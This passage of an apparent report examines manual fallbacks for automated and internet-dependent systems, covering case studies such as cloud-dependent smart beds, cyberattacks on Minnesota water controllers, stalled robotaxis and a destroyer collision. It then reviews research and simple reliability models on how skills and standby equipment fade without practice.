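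| Minot waterworks, March 2026 | The server that displays readings | Read the gauges on site | 16 hours | Nobody, according to the city |
| San Francisco robotaxis, December 2025 | Traffic lights, then remote assistance | Drive a stalled car away, after reaching it | Until the next day | People waiting for an ambulance and fire crews |
| British landlines, being withdrawn | Power to the phone line in a power cut | Use a mobile phone or a backup battery | As long as the power cut, less the battery's life | People with care alarms, above all |
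| USS *John S. McCain*, August 2017 | The crew's understanding of who was steering | Steer from the stern | About three minutes | Ten sailors died |

### Beds with buttons that needed the internet

Eight Sleep makes the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools a bed to between 13 and 43°C (55 and 110°F). The company also sells a motorised base that raises the sleeper's back. Owners can use a phone app, buttons on the Pod, or a subscription service called Autopilot that chooses the temperature for them.

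Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) went down at about 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*. A fault in the domain name system, which computers use to find one another's addresses, caused the outage. Harding (2025), in *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*, quotes an owner of a Pod smart bed who woke up too hot and kept double-tapping it to cool it. Nothing happened, and the owner learned why only in the morning. The Pod's buttons needed an internet connection too, so they failed along with the app. One woman unplugged her bed, which stops the heat but can't lower a base that has stuck upright.

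Amazon reported that all its services were back to normal by 6:01 p.m., about 15 hours after the outage began (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). A few Eight Sleep beds took longer, and the company declared everything normal on the Tuesday. The reported harm was lost sleep. Bed temperature is hardly essential for someone who can move to the sofa, but a person who needs help getting out of bed would have been much worse off.

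Eight Sleep began shipping an "outage mode" the day after the failure. It lets the phone app connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth to turn the Pod on or off, change its temperature and flatten the base. This requires a charged phone but no server. The company may have already been working on it, since a customer said it had promised an offline mode after an earlier outage in June. Even so, the speed of the fix suggests that local control was not technically difficult. Harding suggests that the company had a commercial reason to leave it out, since it is harder to persuade owners that they need a subscription, which starts at $199 a year, if the bed works well offline.

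This is the clearest of the six cases because the product, the cloud service and the customers stayed the same, and one missing feature explains nearly all of what went wrong.

### Minnesota's water systems

The attackers who struck Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026 targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and reached ones that were directly exposed to the internet. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which stopped operators from monitoring or controlling the equipment, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attacks affected more than 30 of the state's municipal water systems, but Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, could name only four: Braham, Maple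 Plain, Plymouth and South St. Paul.

The manual work differed among the four, though news reports generally described all of them as running by hand. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost its cellular links to two water towers and several lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. Its crews worked without those links from Sunday night until Tuesday afternoon, with no effect on water levels or quality, according to the City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026). The public works director told MPR News that staff had to go out to the sites "just to ensure they were functioning and running properly". Much of the equipment had probably kept running under its own local controls, with staff replacing the lost signal rather than the pumps' automation.

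Maple Plain declared a local emergency and ended it two days later, but its water service never stopped, according to City of Maple Plain (2026). South St. Paul also kept its services running while some automated controls were out.

Braham, with about 1,700 residents, had the most serious trouble of the four. The attackers shut down the controls for its well and treatment plant. The mayor said there was power but nothing to direct the water. For a time, the town had only the water in its tower, and officials asked people to use less. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump.

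The outage happened on Monday 27 July. The city posted its first notice at about 9:30 a.m., and MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) covered the outage that day. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* wrongly dates it to 13 July.

The reported durations differ mainly because they measure different things. The mayor said staff had the system running within an hour and a half, while WaterWorld reported that the plant was offline for nearly two hours. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, mention "a few hours", but that is how long the city asked residents to save water. Carlson reports only that the water was back by Monday night. About two hours is therefore a fair estimate of the plant's outage, presumably counted from when the operator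 noticed it. The well may have been off for longer, since Plymouth's trouble had started the night before.

The tower mattered as much as the manual control. If each resident of a town of Braham's size used 300 litres a day, the town would need about 21,000 litres an hour, and a 200,000-litre tower would last more than nine hours. These figures are invented, but they show why two hours without a pump need not leave anyone without water. There is no comparable reserve to protect someone whose bed is stuck at 43°C.

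The plant was also protected because nobody could change the chemical doses remotely. The city administrator told Carlson that a person has to be physically in the plant to do that. Changing the doses by hand was the normal method, so the attackers had no remote dosing control to take over.

Braham then disconnected the plant from the internet. In early August, the city's two-person public works department was still making every change on site, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). This is a tiny version of the isolation that CI Fortify recommends. The mayor said that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget.

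### Towns where people did lose water

Clayton County, near Atlanta, fared worse that week. A pump station failed there at around 1 a.m. on 27 July. Some customers had low pressure and others had no water, but crews restored the pressure by around 4 a.m., according to *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* (Williams, 2026). The county's water authority later said that unauthorised cyber activity may have caused or contributed to the failure. It had told customers to boil their water as a precaution, and lifted the advice the next day after tests.

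The crews were about as quick as Braham's, but they started after customers had lost pressure. Even a short loss can matter, because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when the pressure drops. A manual fallback that takes three hours to start may therefore restore the supply too late to prevent contamination.

CISA (2026) said that attacks of this type had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". Manual operation could last partly because of how operators regain access to a locked controller. The manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, told customers to turn off the power and remove and reinstall the batteries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This erases the controller's program and address, so a waterworks without a clean copy of the program has to keep working by hand until somebody rewrites it.

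### Reading gauges in Minot

Minot, North Dakota, supplies water to about 80,000 people. On 14 March 2026, staff at its treatment plant found ransomware on the server that collects the plant's gauge readings. They unplugged the server and spent about 16 hours checking gauges on site, according to The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack*. The city reported that the water stayed safe and the storage tanks kept their pressure.

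This outage lasted about as long as the one that stopped the beds. Minot's customers noticed nothing, but the attackers had also left the city with an easier problem. In StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack*, a spokeswoman compared the system to a dashboard, so the city seems to have lost a way to monitor the plant rather than the ability to run it. Staff already read the gauges by hand on ordinary days and only had to do it more often. This routine worked, and it is close to the manual option in constant use that Geer demands.

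The plant went back to an old server while staff prepared a new one. The city manager said he wished he had brought senior officials and the police chief together sooner.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. The traffic lights went out, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop in the road.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When uncertain, a car may also request confirmation of its choice from a remote employee. The employee can send advice but doesn't drive the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). During the outage, the cars coped fairly well at first. A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that by evening the cars were sending more requests than remote staff could keep up with, The Voice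 of San Francisco reported.

A small shortage of staff is enough to produce a long queue. If 20 employees each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can clear 40 a minute. No car waits long when 35 requests arrive each minute, but when 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

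Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, most crossings did not involve one. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stoppages, not cars, and one car can stall several times.

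At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA's account mentions no resulting injuries. Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

This case falls between "fallback present" and "fallback absent". Unlike the Zoox vehicles, Waymo's Jaguars still had a steering wheel and pedals, so somebody who knew how to take a car out of automatic mode could drive it away. But the cars had no driver close by. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and police or fire crews moved at least two of them. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but city officials told the company that removing the cars was not the city's job, and Waymo accepted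 this.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His description fits the queue, since human supervision failed when one event triggered hundreds of requests at once. Cars that were uncertain automatically stopped to wait, which put them in other people's way.

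Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency. The software change means the cars need to ask people for help less often, so supporters of automatic fallback can cite this case as readily as supporters of manual control.

San Francisco's complaints continued. After gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for robotaxis at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

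### Landlines without power from the exchange

For most of the telephone's history, a British landline drew its power from the local exchange, which had its own batteries and generators. A plain corded phone therefore kept working when the house lost electricity. Phone companies are now replacing these lines with calls over broadband, and the industry's deadline for retiring the old network is 31 January 2027. The new service needs a router, which stops working when the mains power fails.

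About 1.8 million people in Britain rely on care alarms. An elderly person who falls presses a button on a pendant, and a box in the house dials a monitoring centre. The box usually has a battery, but if its line runs through the router, it cannot place the call when the router stops working. Some newer alarms use the mobile network instead.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, expects phone companies to offer at least one way of reaching the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. They must provide it free to customers who depend on their landline, for instance because they have no mobile signal at home. It is usually a mobile phone or a battery for the router.

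An hour of backup power is enough for a blown fuse or a short fault in the street, but it helps little in a disaster like Storm Arwen, which cut power to about a million British homes in November 2021 and left almost 4,000 of them without it for more than a week. Mobile masts can also lose power in such a storm, so people may be unable to use a mobile instead of the landline. BT paused its switchover in March 2022 and admitted that it had underestimated the disruption.

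Some alarms didn't work on the new lines even when the power was on. Virgin Media reported serious incidents involving alarm users. In December 2023, the main phone companies agreed with the government to stop moving customers against their will until better protection was in place. They also promised to work towards batteries that last longer than an hour. Two years later, Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for putting alarm users at risk during the switch.

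The old telephone line was an imperfect fallback. Storms bring down telephone poles as well as power lines, and many homes had cordless phones, which need mains electricity. Some households had therefore lost their fallback without noticing, years before the phone company removed it.

Landlines offer one of the better comparisons because the same person in the same house had a phone powered by the exchange one month and one that depended on a mains-powered router the next. But good figures on the harm are hard to get, because the emergency service has no record when someone tries to call an ambulance on a dead phone.

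### Touchscreens on a destroyer

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore in a busy shipping lane. Its crew steered and set the speed on touchscreens, which had replaced physical throttles. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to do both jobs and ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the throttles. The crew moved the steering to that console as well without realising it.

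The helmsman then reported that he could not steer. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor reduced power to the left propeller but not the right, because the two throttles on the screen were not linked. The right propeller pushed harder than the left for more than a minute, which swung the ship left into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

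The steering had worked throughout, but from a different console. The ship had a manual fallback, a station in the stern from which sailors could steer. They took control there, but too late to avoid the tanker. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also found that the design of the touchscreens had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

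Manual control is not always safe. The investigators also found that the crew were steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidentally moving control from one console to another.

In 2019 the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with this system, after crews asked for them in a survey. A sailor can feel whether two side-by-side levers match, and an officer can see it from across the bridge. But a lever may depend on the same computer as the screen, so the Navy's decision is better evidence for controls that people can understand at a glance than for manual fallback.

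### How much AI was involved

The robotaxi case is the only one in which AI decisions clearly contributed to the harm. The cars' software determined when to cross a junction and when to ask for help, and its cautious decisions led to a backlog of requests.

The beds are a borderline case. *Incident 1243* in the AI Incident Database lists the outage as an AI incident because the Pods reportedly rely on a machine-learning program in the cloud to regulate their temperature. But the program made no error, and a bed controlled by a simple timer on the same servers would have got stuck in the same way. AI may have helped to create the dependence on those servers, since Autopilot was the feature the company most wanted to sell.

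None of these cases involved AI control. The water attacks involved ordinary controllers and displays, the landlines involve electricity and networks, and the destroyer had conventional software with a confusing screen. The cases are still relevant to AI-controlled equipment, because a pump with no working controls is useless whether a timer or a language model used to control it.

However, none of the six tested a fallback against a wrong but plausible command from an AI control layer in a house, building or utility. Braham's operator could at least see that the well had stopped. The destroyer's crew came closer to that problem, because their equipment was working but they misunderstood what it was doing. They had a fallback at the other end of the ship, but it didn't save them.

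### Cases that nobody reports

The published cases may make lacking a fallback look worse than it is, because journalists choose stories that readers will remember. A luxury bed that overheats its owner makes a better story than a heating system that switches to its stored schedule. Owners whose devices kept working during the same cloud outage had no reason to tell a reporter, and brief failures of devices without a fallback go unreported when they do no harm.

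Successes at utilities are at least as easy to miss. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had deliberately kept internet-connected technology out of his wastewater system. Because the attackers could not get into a plant like his, it would not appear on any list of places that coped with the attack.

Minnesota's count of 30 or more affected systems also doesn't show how often manual operation succeeded. The state used "impacted" for any system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity, and said that this did not always mean an interruption to service, so some towns may have needed no fallback. The state treats the identities of the others as non-public, so outsiders cannot tell how many switched to manual control, how many tried and failed, and how many had nothing to switch to. Michigan had nine affected systems by 1 August,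 according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). An official said they were all operating "safely", but that doesn't show what their staff had to do.

Most of the reassuring accounts come from the cities themselves, which had good reason to prevent panic and perhaps also to avoid blame. The claim that customers in Plymouth and Minot noticed nothing is easy to believe, since thousands of people with dry taps would have complained. But outsiders are less likely to find out about near misses.

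### What else differed between the cases

Even a complete list of failures would not allow a simple comparison between beds and waterworks. A waterworks has paid operators, tanks that keep supplying water while they respond, and a legal duty to maintain service. When an Eight Sleep bed fails at night, the only person there to deal with it may be a user who has just woken up, so the missing button matters more than it would if trained staff were present.

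Harm also doesn't correlate with whether a fallback was present. The worst outcome in the table, ten deaths, occurred when a ship with an emergency steering station collided with a tanker. The beds had almost no fallback, but their owners only lost some sleep. The difference comes mostly from what was at stake in each case.

A better approach is to imagine each case with only the fallback changed. If the Pods had had their Bluetooth mode on 20 October, it would have prevented nearly all the reported trouble. If Braham had been unable to run its pump by hand, the tower would have kept emptying until someone repaired or replaced the controller, which could have taken hours or days. Without readable gauges, Minot would have had to guess its tank levels or shut the plant. In San Francisco, more people able to move the cars would have helped, but so would more remote staff or less cautious software.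 Either better throttles or better training with the old screens might have prevented the *John S. McCain* collision.

This reasoning fairly strongly supports the claim that a fallback reduces harm when somebody is nearby, knows what to do, and is left enough time by the system to do it. It shows little about how large the reduction is. The destroyer case shows how badly things can go when people don't know what to do and the system leaves them too little time.

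### A fairer comparison

The July attacks are the closest to a fair test. The same kind of intrusion hit many similar systems within a few days, and the attackers seem to have picked targets by which controllers were exposed, not by which towns could run a pump by hand. The FBI and EPA found that the effect on a victim depended on four factors: whether the controller only monitored equipment or also operated it, which model it was, what function it supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. This is the most direct official evidence in any of these cases that a manual fallback made a difference. But the agencies published no figures, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of manual operation from the effects of the other three factors.

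To test whether failures are worse where the manual fallback was removed, researchers would need the records of every system attacked, including the non-public ones, perhaps with the names removed. They would have to establish from documents written before the attack whether each system had a manual mode and when staff last used it. Otherwise, people will tend to judge a town's fallback by how well the town coped. The researchers would also have to choose a measure of harm in advance, such as the number of customers without adequate pressure multiplied by the number of hours the problem lasted.

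They could then compare systems with the same controller doing the same job and about the same amount of stored water. Some good matches probably exist, because the FBI and EPA noted that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims.

Thirty systems would probably be too few to show whether failures are more common without a manual fallback. Suppose that 2 of 20 systems with a working manual mode lose service, as do 4 of 10 systems without one. The failure rate is then four times as high without the fallback, 40% against 10%. But even if the fallback made no difference, at least four of the six failures would fall in the smaller group by chance about one time in 13. With three times as many systems and the same failure rates, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance falls to about one in 750. These numbers are invented, but because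 a larger sample helps this much, investigators should probably pool the records of all seven or more states instead of leaving each to study its own.

A fair comparison would also have to count the resources fallbacks require and any harm they cause, which a study that recorded only the towns manual control had helped would miss. Braham's two employees can't do other work while running the plant in person, and a tired operator can open the wrong valve.

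For household devices, the easiest test is to compare the same product before and after its maker adds a fallback. Eight Sleep's beds had outages in June and October 2025, before they had an offline mode. The company could compare complaints from those outages with complaints from the next cloud outage, and count how many owners found the new mode.

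## Whether people and standby controls work when needed

The *John S. McCain* had an emergency steering station and still hit a tanker. A manual fallback prevents harm only if the equipment works after months or years idle and somebody can use it in time. The best studies of how people cope took place in cockpits, hospitals and simulators, so applying their results to a real pump or boiler takes some care.

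### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why operators often struggle to take over from a machine. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including responding to unusual faults.

An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-judged actions. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the temperature or pressure swing back and forth. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is already in trouble, which requires more skill than normal, but lack of practice has weakened their skills.

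Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time. Watching a screen all day is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happens.

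Her paper is mostly argument and contains few measurements. It is also about trained operators who lose a skill, whereas many householders never learned the skill.

### Pilots without their flight computer

Airline pilots spend much of their time supervising automatic systems. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, flew parts of the route with the autopilot and other parts by hand.

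The pilots still handled the aircraft well. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the automatic aids off. Even so, when the pilots flew the arrival without those aids, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

Keeping track of the flight was much harder. None of the pilots still practised navigating without the flight computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. When they had to, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

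The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and fed them false readings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

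For a boiler, this suggests that people are more likely to choose the wrong valve, or trust a thermometer stuck at 25°C, than to have trouble turning the valve. The researchers tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand very thoroughly at the start of their careers, while a householder who has never pressed the button on the relay box has no such training to rely on.

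### Doctors after three months with AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

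In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It is less clear that AI caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, so the mix of patients and the doctors' workload may have changed. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the old rate, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, one might have expected the AI to make up for it.

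Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If AI was responsible, they had probably come to rely on it and looked less carefully, which is roughly what Budzyń and colleagues suspect.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found no decline in doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI. It covers three years at a single centre where half of the examination units had AI, and compares 4,712 patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on work, calls the Polish result contested and finds little other field evidence that AI weakens people's unaided work.

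Spotting a faint growth is more like noticing a wrong pressure reading than opening a valve. The Polish study is therefore a reason to worry about operators who watch an AI run a waterworks, but it doesn't show whether they could run the pumps themselves.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Randomised trials are better at showing cause, but the new ones on AI cover minutes, not years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The analysis of the second covered 585 people, about half of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through 11 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

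People who had had access to the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Among those with access, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. The second comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how to use the AI.

The participants were paid the same whatever they scored, whereas an operator responsible for a town's water would presumably try harder. The trial also can't show that someone who has run pumps for 20 years will forget how. It is more relevant to a new operator who asks an assistant about every unfamiliar reading and never has to work one out.

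### A simulated water plant

The evidence closest to a waterworks comes from Bochum, Germany. For *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated plant that uses valves, heaters and tanks to separate wastewater into water and gas. The students had to carry out about 13 steps in the right order within three or four minutes, and the researchers measured the gas.

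All the students trained for two hours in week 1. In week 2, some did four practice start-ups with the manual, some did one start-up as a test, and some did written exercises such as putting the steps in order. Each of these sessions took about half an hour. A control group had no session. In week 3, everybody had to start the plant without help. The table shows their average output in litres on the first attempt.

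| Session in week 2 | Fixed order of steps | Later steps depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Written exercises | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| One start-up as a test | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Four practice start-ups | 207 | 106 | 294 |

With the fixed order, students who had no session in week 2 had averaged 337 litres in week 1, so their output fell by three-quarters in two weeks. Part of that fall comes from comparing each student's best of four attempts in week 1 with the first attempt in week 3. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, but each group had only about 20 students and results varied widely within groups, so the ranking of the three kinds of session is uncertain. The students were also beginners, and a technician with ten years at the same plant would surely remember more.

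Start-up is one of the times when people in real plants still do a lot by hand. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) cites a US Chemical Safety Board warning to plants to take special care when restarting after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The researchers had 76 students start the same simulated plant two weeks after training. Before the start-up, half of them had to do a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of two unfriendly people in white coats.

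The stress did not reduce the students' output, but it made them worse at a second task, reporting the level of one tank every 50 seconds. An operator under pressure at a waterworks might therefore get the pumps running but fail to notice that a tank is about to overflow. Students without a refresher session did significantly worse overall.

### The argument against fallback paths

If people and equipment are unreliable in a mode they rarely use, designers could remove that mode. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never builds fallbacks into its online services. He defines a fallback as a different method of getting the same result when the usual one fails.

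His main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery speeds beside its products. The database that held them couldn't keep up with the requests, so each web server kept a cache, a stored copy of recent answers. If its cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

This worked for some months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database instead, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would still have seen pages, but with no delivery speeds.

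Engineers were unlikely to find this fault by testing one machine, because it appeared only when many caches failed together. AWS adds that a fault in a fallback can stay hidden for years, until after the people who wrote the program have forgotten how it works.

Physical fallbacks can fail in the same way if they depend on something that many users share. Suppose a bad update makes 10,000 homes switch from heat pumps that use 2 kW each to backup heaters that use 6 kW. The grid would have to supply another 40 MW, probably on a cold night when it has little spare capacity, and a blackout would stop both types of heating. Waymo's overloaded remote staff were also a shared backup. A hand-wheel on a single valve carries much less of this risk.

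The argument is weaker where people cannot wait. A person at a locked fire exit can't try again a minute later, as a shopper can when a page fails to load. AWS accepts this for the physical world, giving the example of an airport whose display boards fail. Staff then have to write the flights on whiteboards, even though these are hard to read and keep up to date.

Amazon's engineers prefer to make the main system more reliable or to send data in advance. For example, they give servers login credentials that last many hours, so the servers keep working through a short interruption in the supply. An AI control layer could do the same by sending a thermostat the next day's settings every evening. If the maker's server failed overnight, the thermostat would follow those settings without having to change modes.

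Much like Geer, AWS recommends using an essential fallback as often as possible in normal operation, so that it becomes as dependable as the main system. A waterworks could do this by alternating between its main and standby pumps every week.

### The arithmetic of hidden failures

A seized valve in a standby system is a hidden failure until somebody tries to turn it. Suppose that such faults arise at a constant rate of λ a year, and that each test finds any fault and leads to an immediate repair. If tests are *T* years apart, the fallback is unavailable for an average share of the time

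U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

If λ = 0.05, there is one fault in 20 years on average. With yearly tests, U is then about 2.5%, because a fault starts on average halfway between two tests and so lasts about half a year, and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Over ten years without a test, U averages about 21%, and by the end of the tenth year there is a 39% chance that the fallback no longer works.

Next, suppose the main control fails *f* = 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. A share β = 10% of those failures also disables the fallback, as a flooded cellar might. When the fallback does work, people use it successfully with probability *p*. The number of failures a year from which nobody recovers is then

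*f* × [1 − (1 − β)(1 − U)*p*].

With yearly tests and *p* = 0.9, this comes to 0.2 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.975 × 0.9] = 0.042, or one unrecovered failure about every 24 years. All these inputs are illustrative, and a real plant would need its own values.

| Fallback | People succeed | Unrecovered failure about every |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 years |
| Untested for ten years | 50% | 8 years |
| Tested yearly | 50% | 9 years |
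| Untested for ten years | 90% | 14 years |
| Tested yearly | 90% | 24 years |
| Tested monthly | 90% | 26 years |
| Tested yearly, no shared causes of failure | 90% | 41 years |

On these figures, testing the valve every year without training the staff adds only about a year to the average time between unrecovered failures, while training the staff without ever testing the valve adds about six. A drill in which the staff operate the valve themselves both trains them and tests the valve. After that, testing every month adds little, and it makes more sense to look for causes that disable both the main system and the fallback, such as a shared power supply. Even with perfect equipment and perfect staff, there would still be one unrecovered failure every 50 years on average, because 10% of failures also disable the fallback.

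The formula can also be used to quantify Amazon's argument. The untested fallback in the second row prevents about 0.07 unrecovered failures a year. If having or operating it causes an equally bad failure more than once every 14 years, the owner would be better off without it.

An owner who wanted 24 years between failures without a fallback would need a main control that failed about a fifth as often. A large cloud company may achieve that, but a village waterworks has to take whatever reliability its suppliers offer. A more reliable main control would also give staff fewer occasions to take over, so *p* might fall unless they practised.

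The formula makes the fallback look better than it is because it treats a broken valve and a confused operator as unrelated. A company that neglects its valves probably neglects its training too.

### Drills that keep a skill alive

People who have to turn a valve by hand may need testing more than once a year, even if a yearly test is enough for the valve itself. Skills fade at very different speeds. A review of studies on health workers, *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, found that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while skill at inserting catheters for dialysis lasts more than a year. Most of those studies tested novices or recent graduates.

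Some regulators already require practice much more often than once a year. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rules for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise certain abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

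These rules are based on hours and landings, so a pilot could satisfy them with most of the automation on. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily tell how often pilots did so. A waterworks can avoid that problem by logging who last ran each pump by hand.

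What people do in a drill also matters. In the Bochum experiments, written exercises barely helped students whose later steps depended on a temperature. This is a reason to distrust drills in which managers only talk through a plan, though such meetings may reveal other problems, such as a missing telephone number.

Practising for the same failure every year may not help much either. Pilots in the 747 simulator who said their regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. A drill organiser could secretly make one gauge read wrongly and see whether anybody checks it against another, much as Fort McCoy cut its power without warning.

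The easiest form of practice may be a little manual work every day, like the gauge reading at Minot. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and using simulators where that is impractical. Some operators take manual control without being asked. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching it to manual.

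### Enough people with the skill

A drill trains only the people who take part. Suppose a water company has 12 operators, two of whom are on duty at any time. If four have practised running the pumps by hand, there is a 42% chance that neither of the two on duty has. If eight have practised, the chance falls to 9%. The company would have to train about eight operators to reach the 90% success rate in the table, even if everyone who had practised always succeeded. A drill staffed by day-shift volunteers would not be enough, even if it lasted 72 hours.

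A company can't wait for a failure before retraining its operators. In an example from Gan and Gan, new training takes four periods to have any effect, and a tenth of existing skill is lost each period. A company that must never have fewer than ten capable operators needs to start with nearly 14, because 13.7 × 0.9³ is about 10.

Better AI may also weaken the reasons to keep that reserve. In the same paper, Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and software both check work for errors. With the most accurate software, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors on normal days, so it stops paying for practice. When the software fails, its staff catch only 21.5%. An organisation with poorer software catches 86.8% on normal days but keeps its staff in practice, and they catch 75% when the software fails. These figures come from a model, not measurements, and the gap shrinks as the staff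 retrain. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it to save money, which is a reason for regulators to set a minimum where other people would bear the harm.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), another economic model, treats keeping people involved as an investment. In the model, their involvement lowers output today, because the AI would have done the work better, but it builds the skill a company needs when the AI fails.
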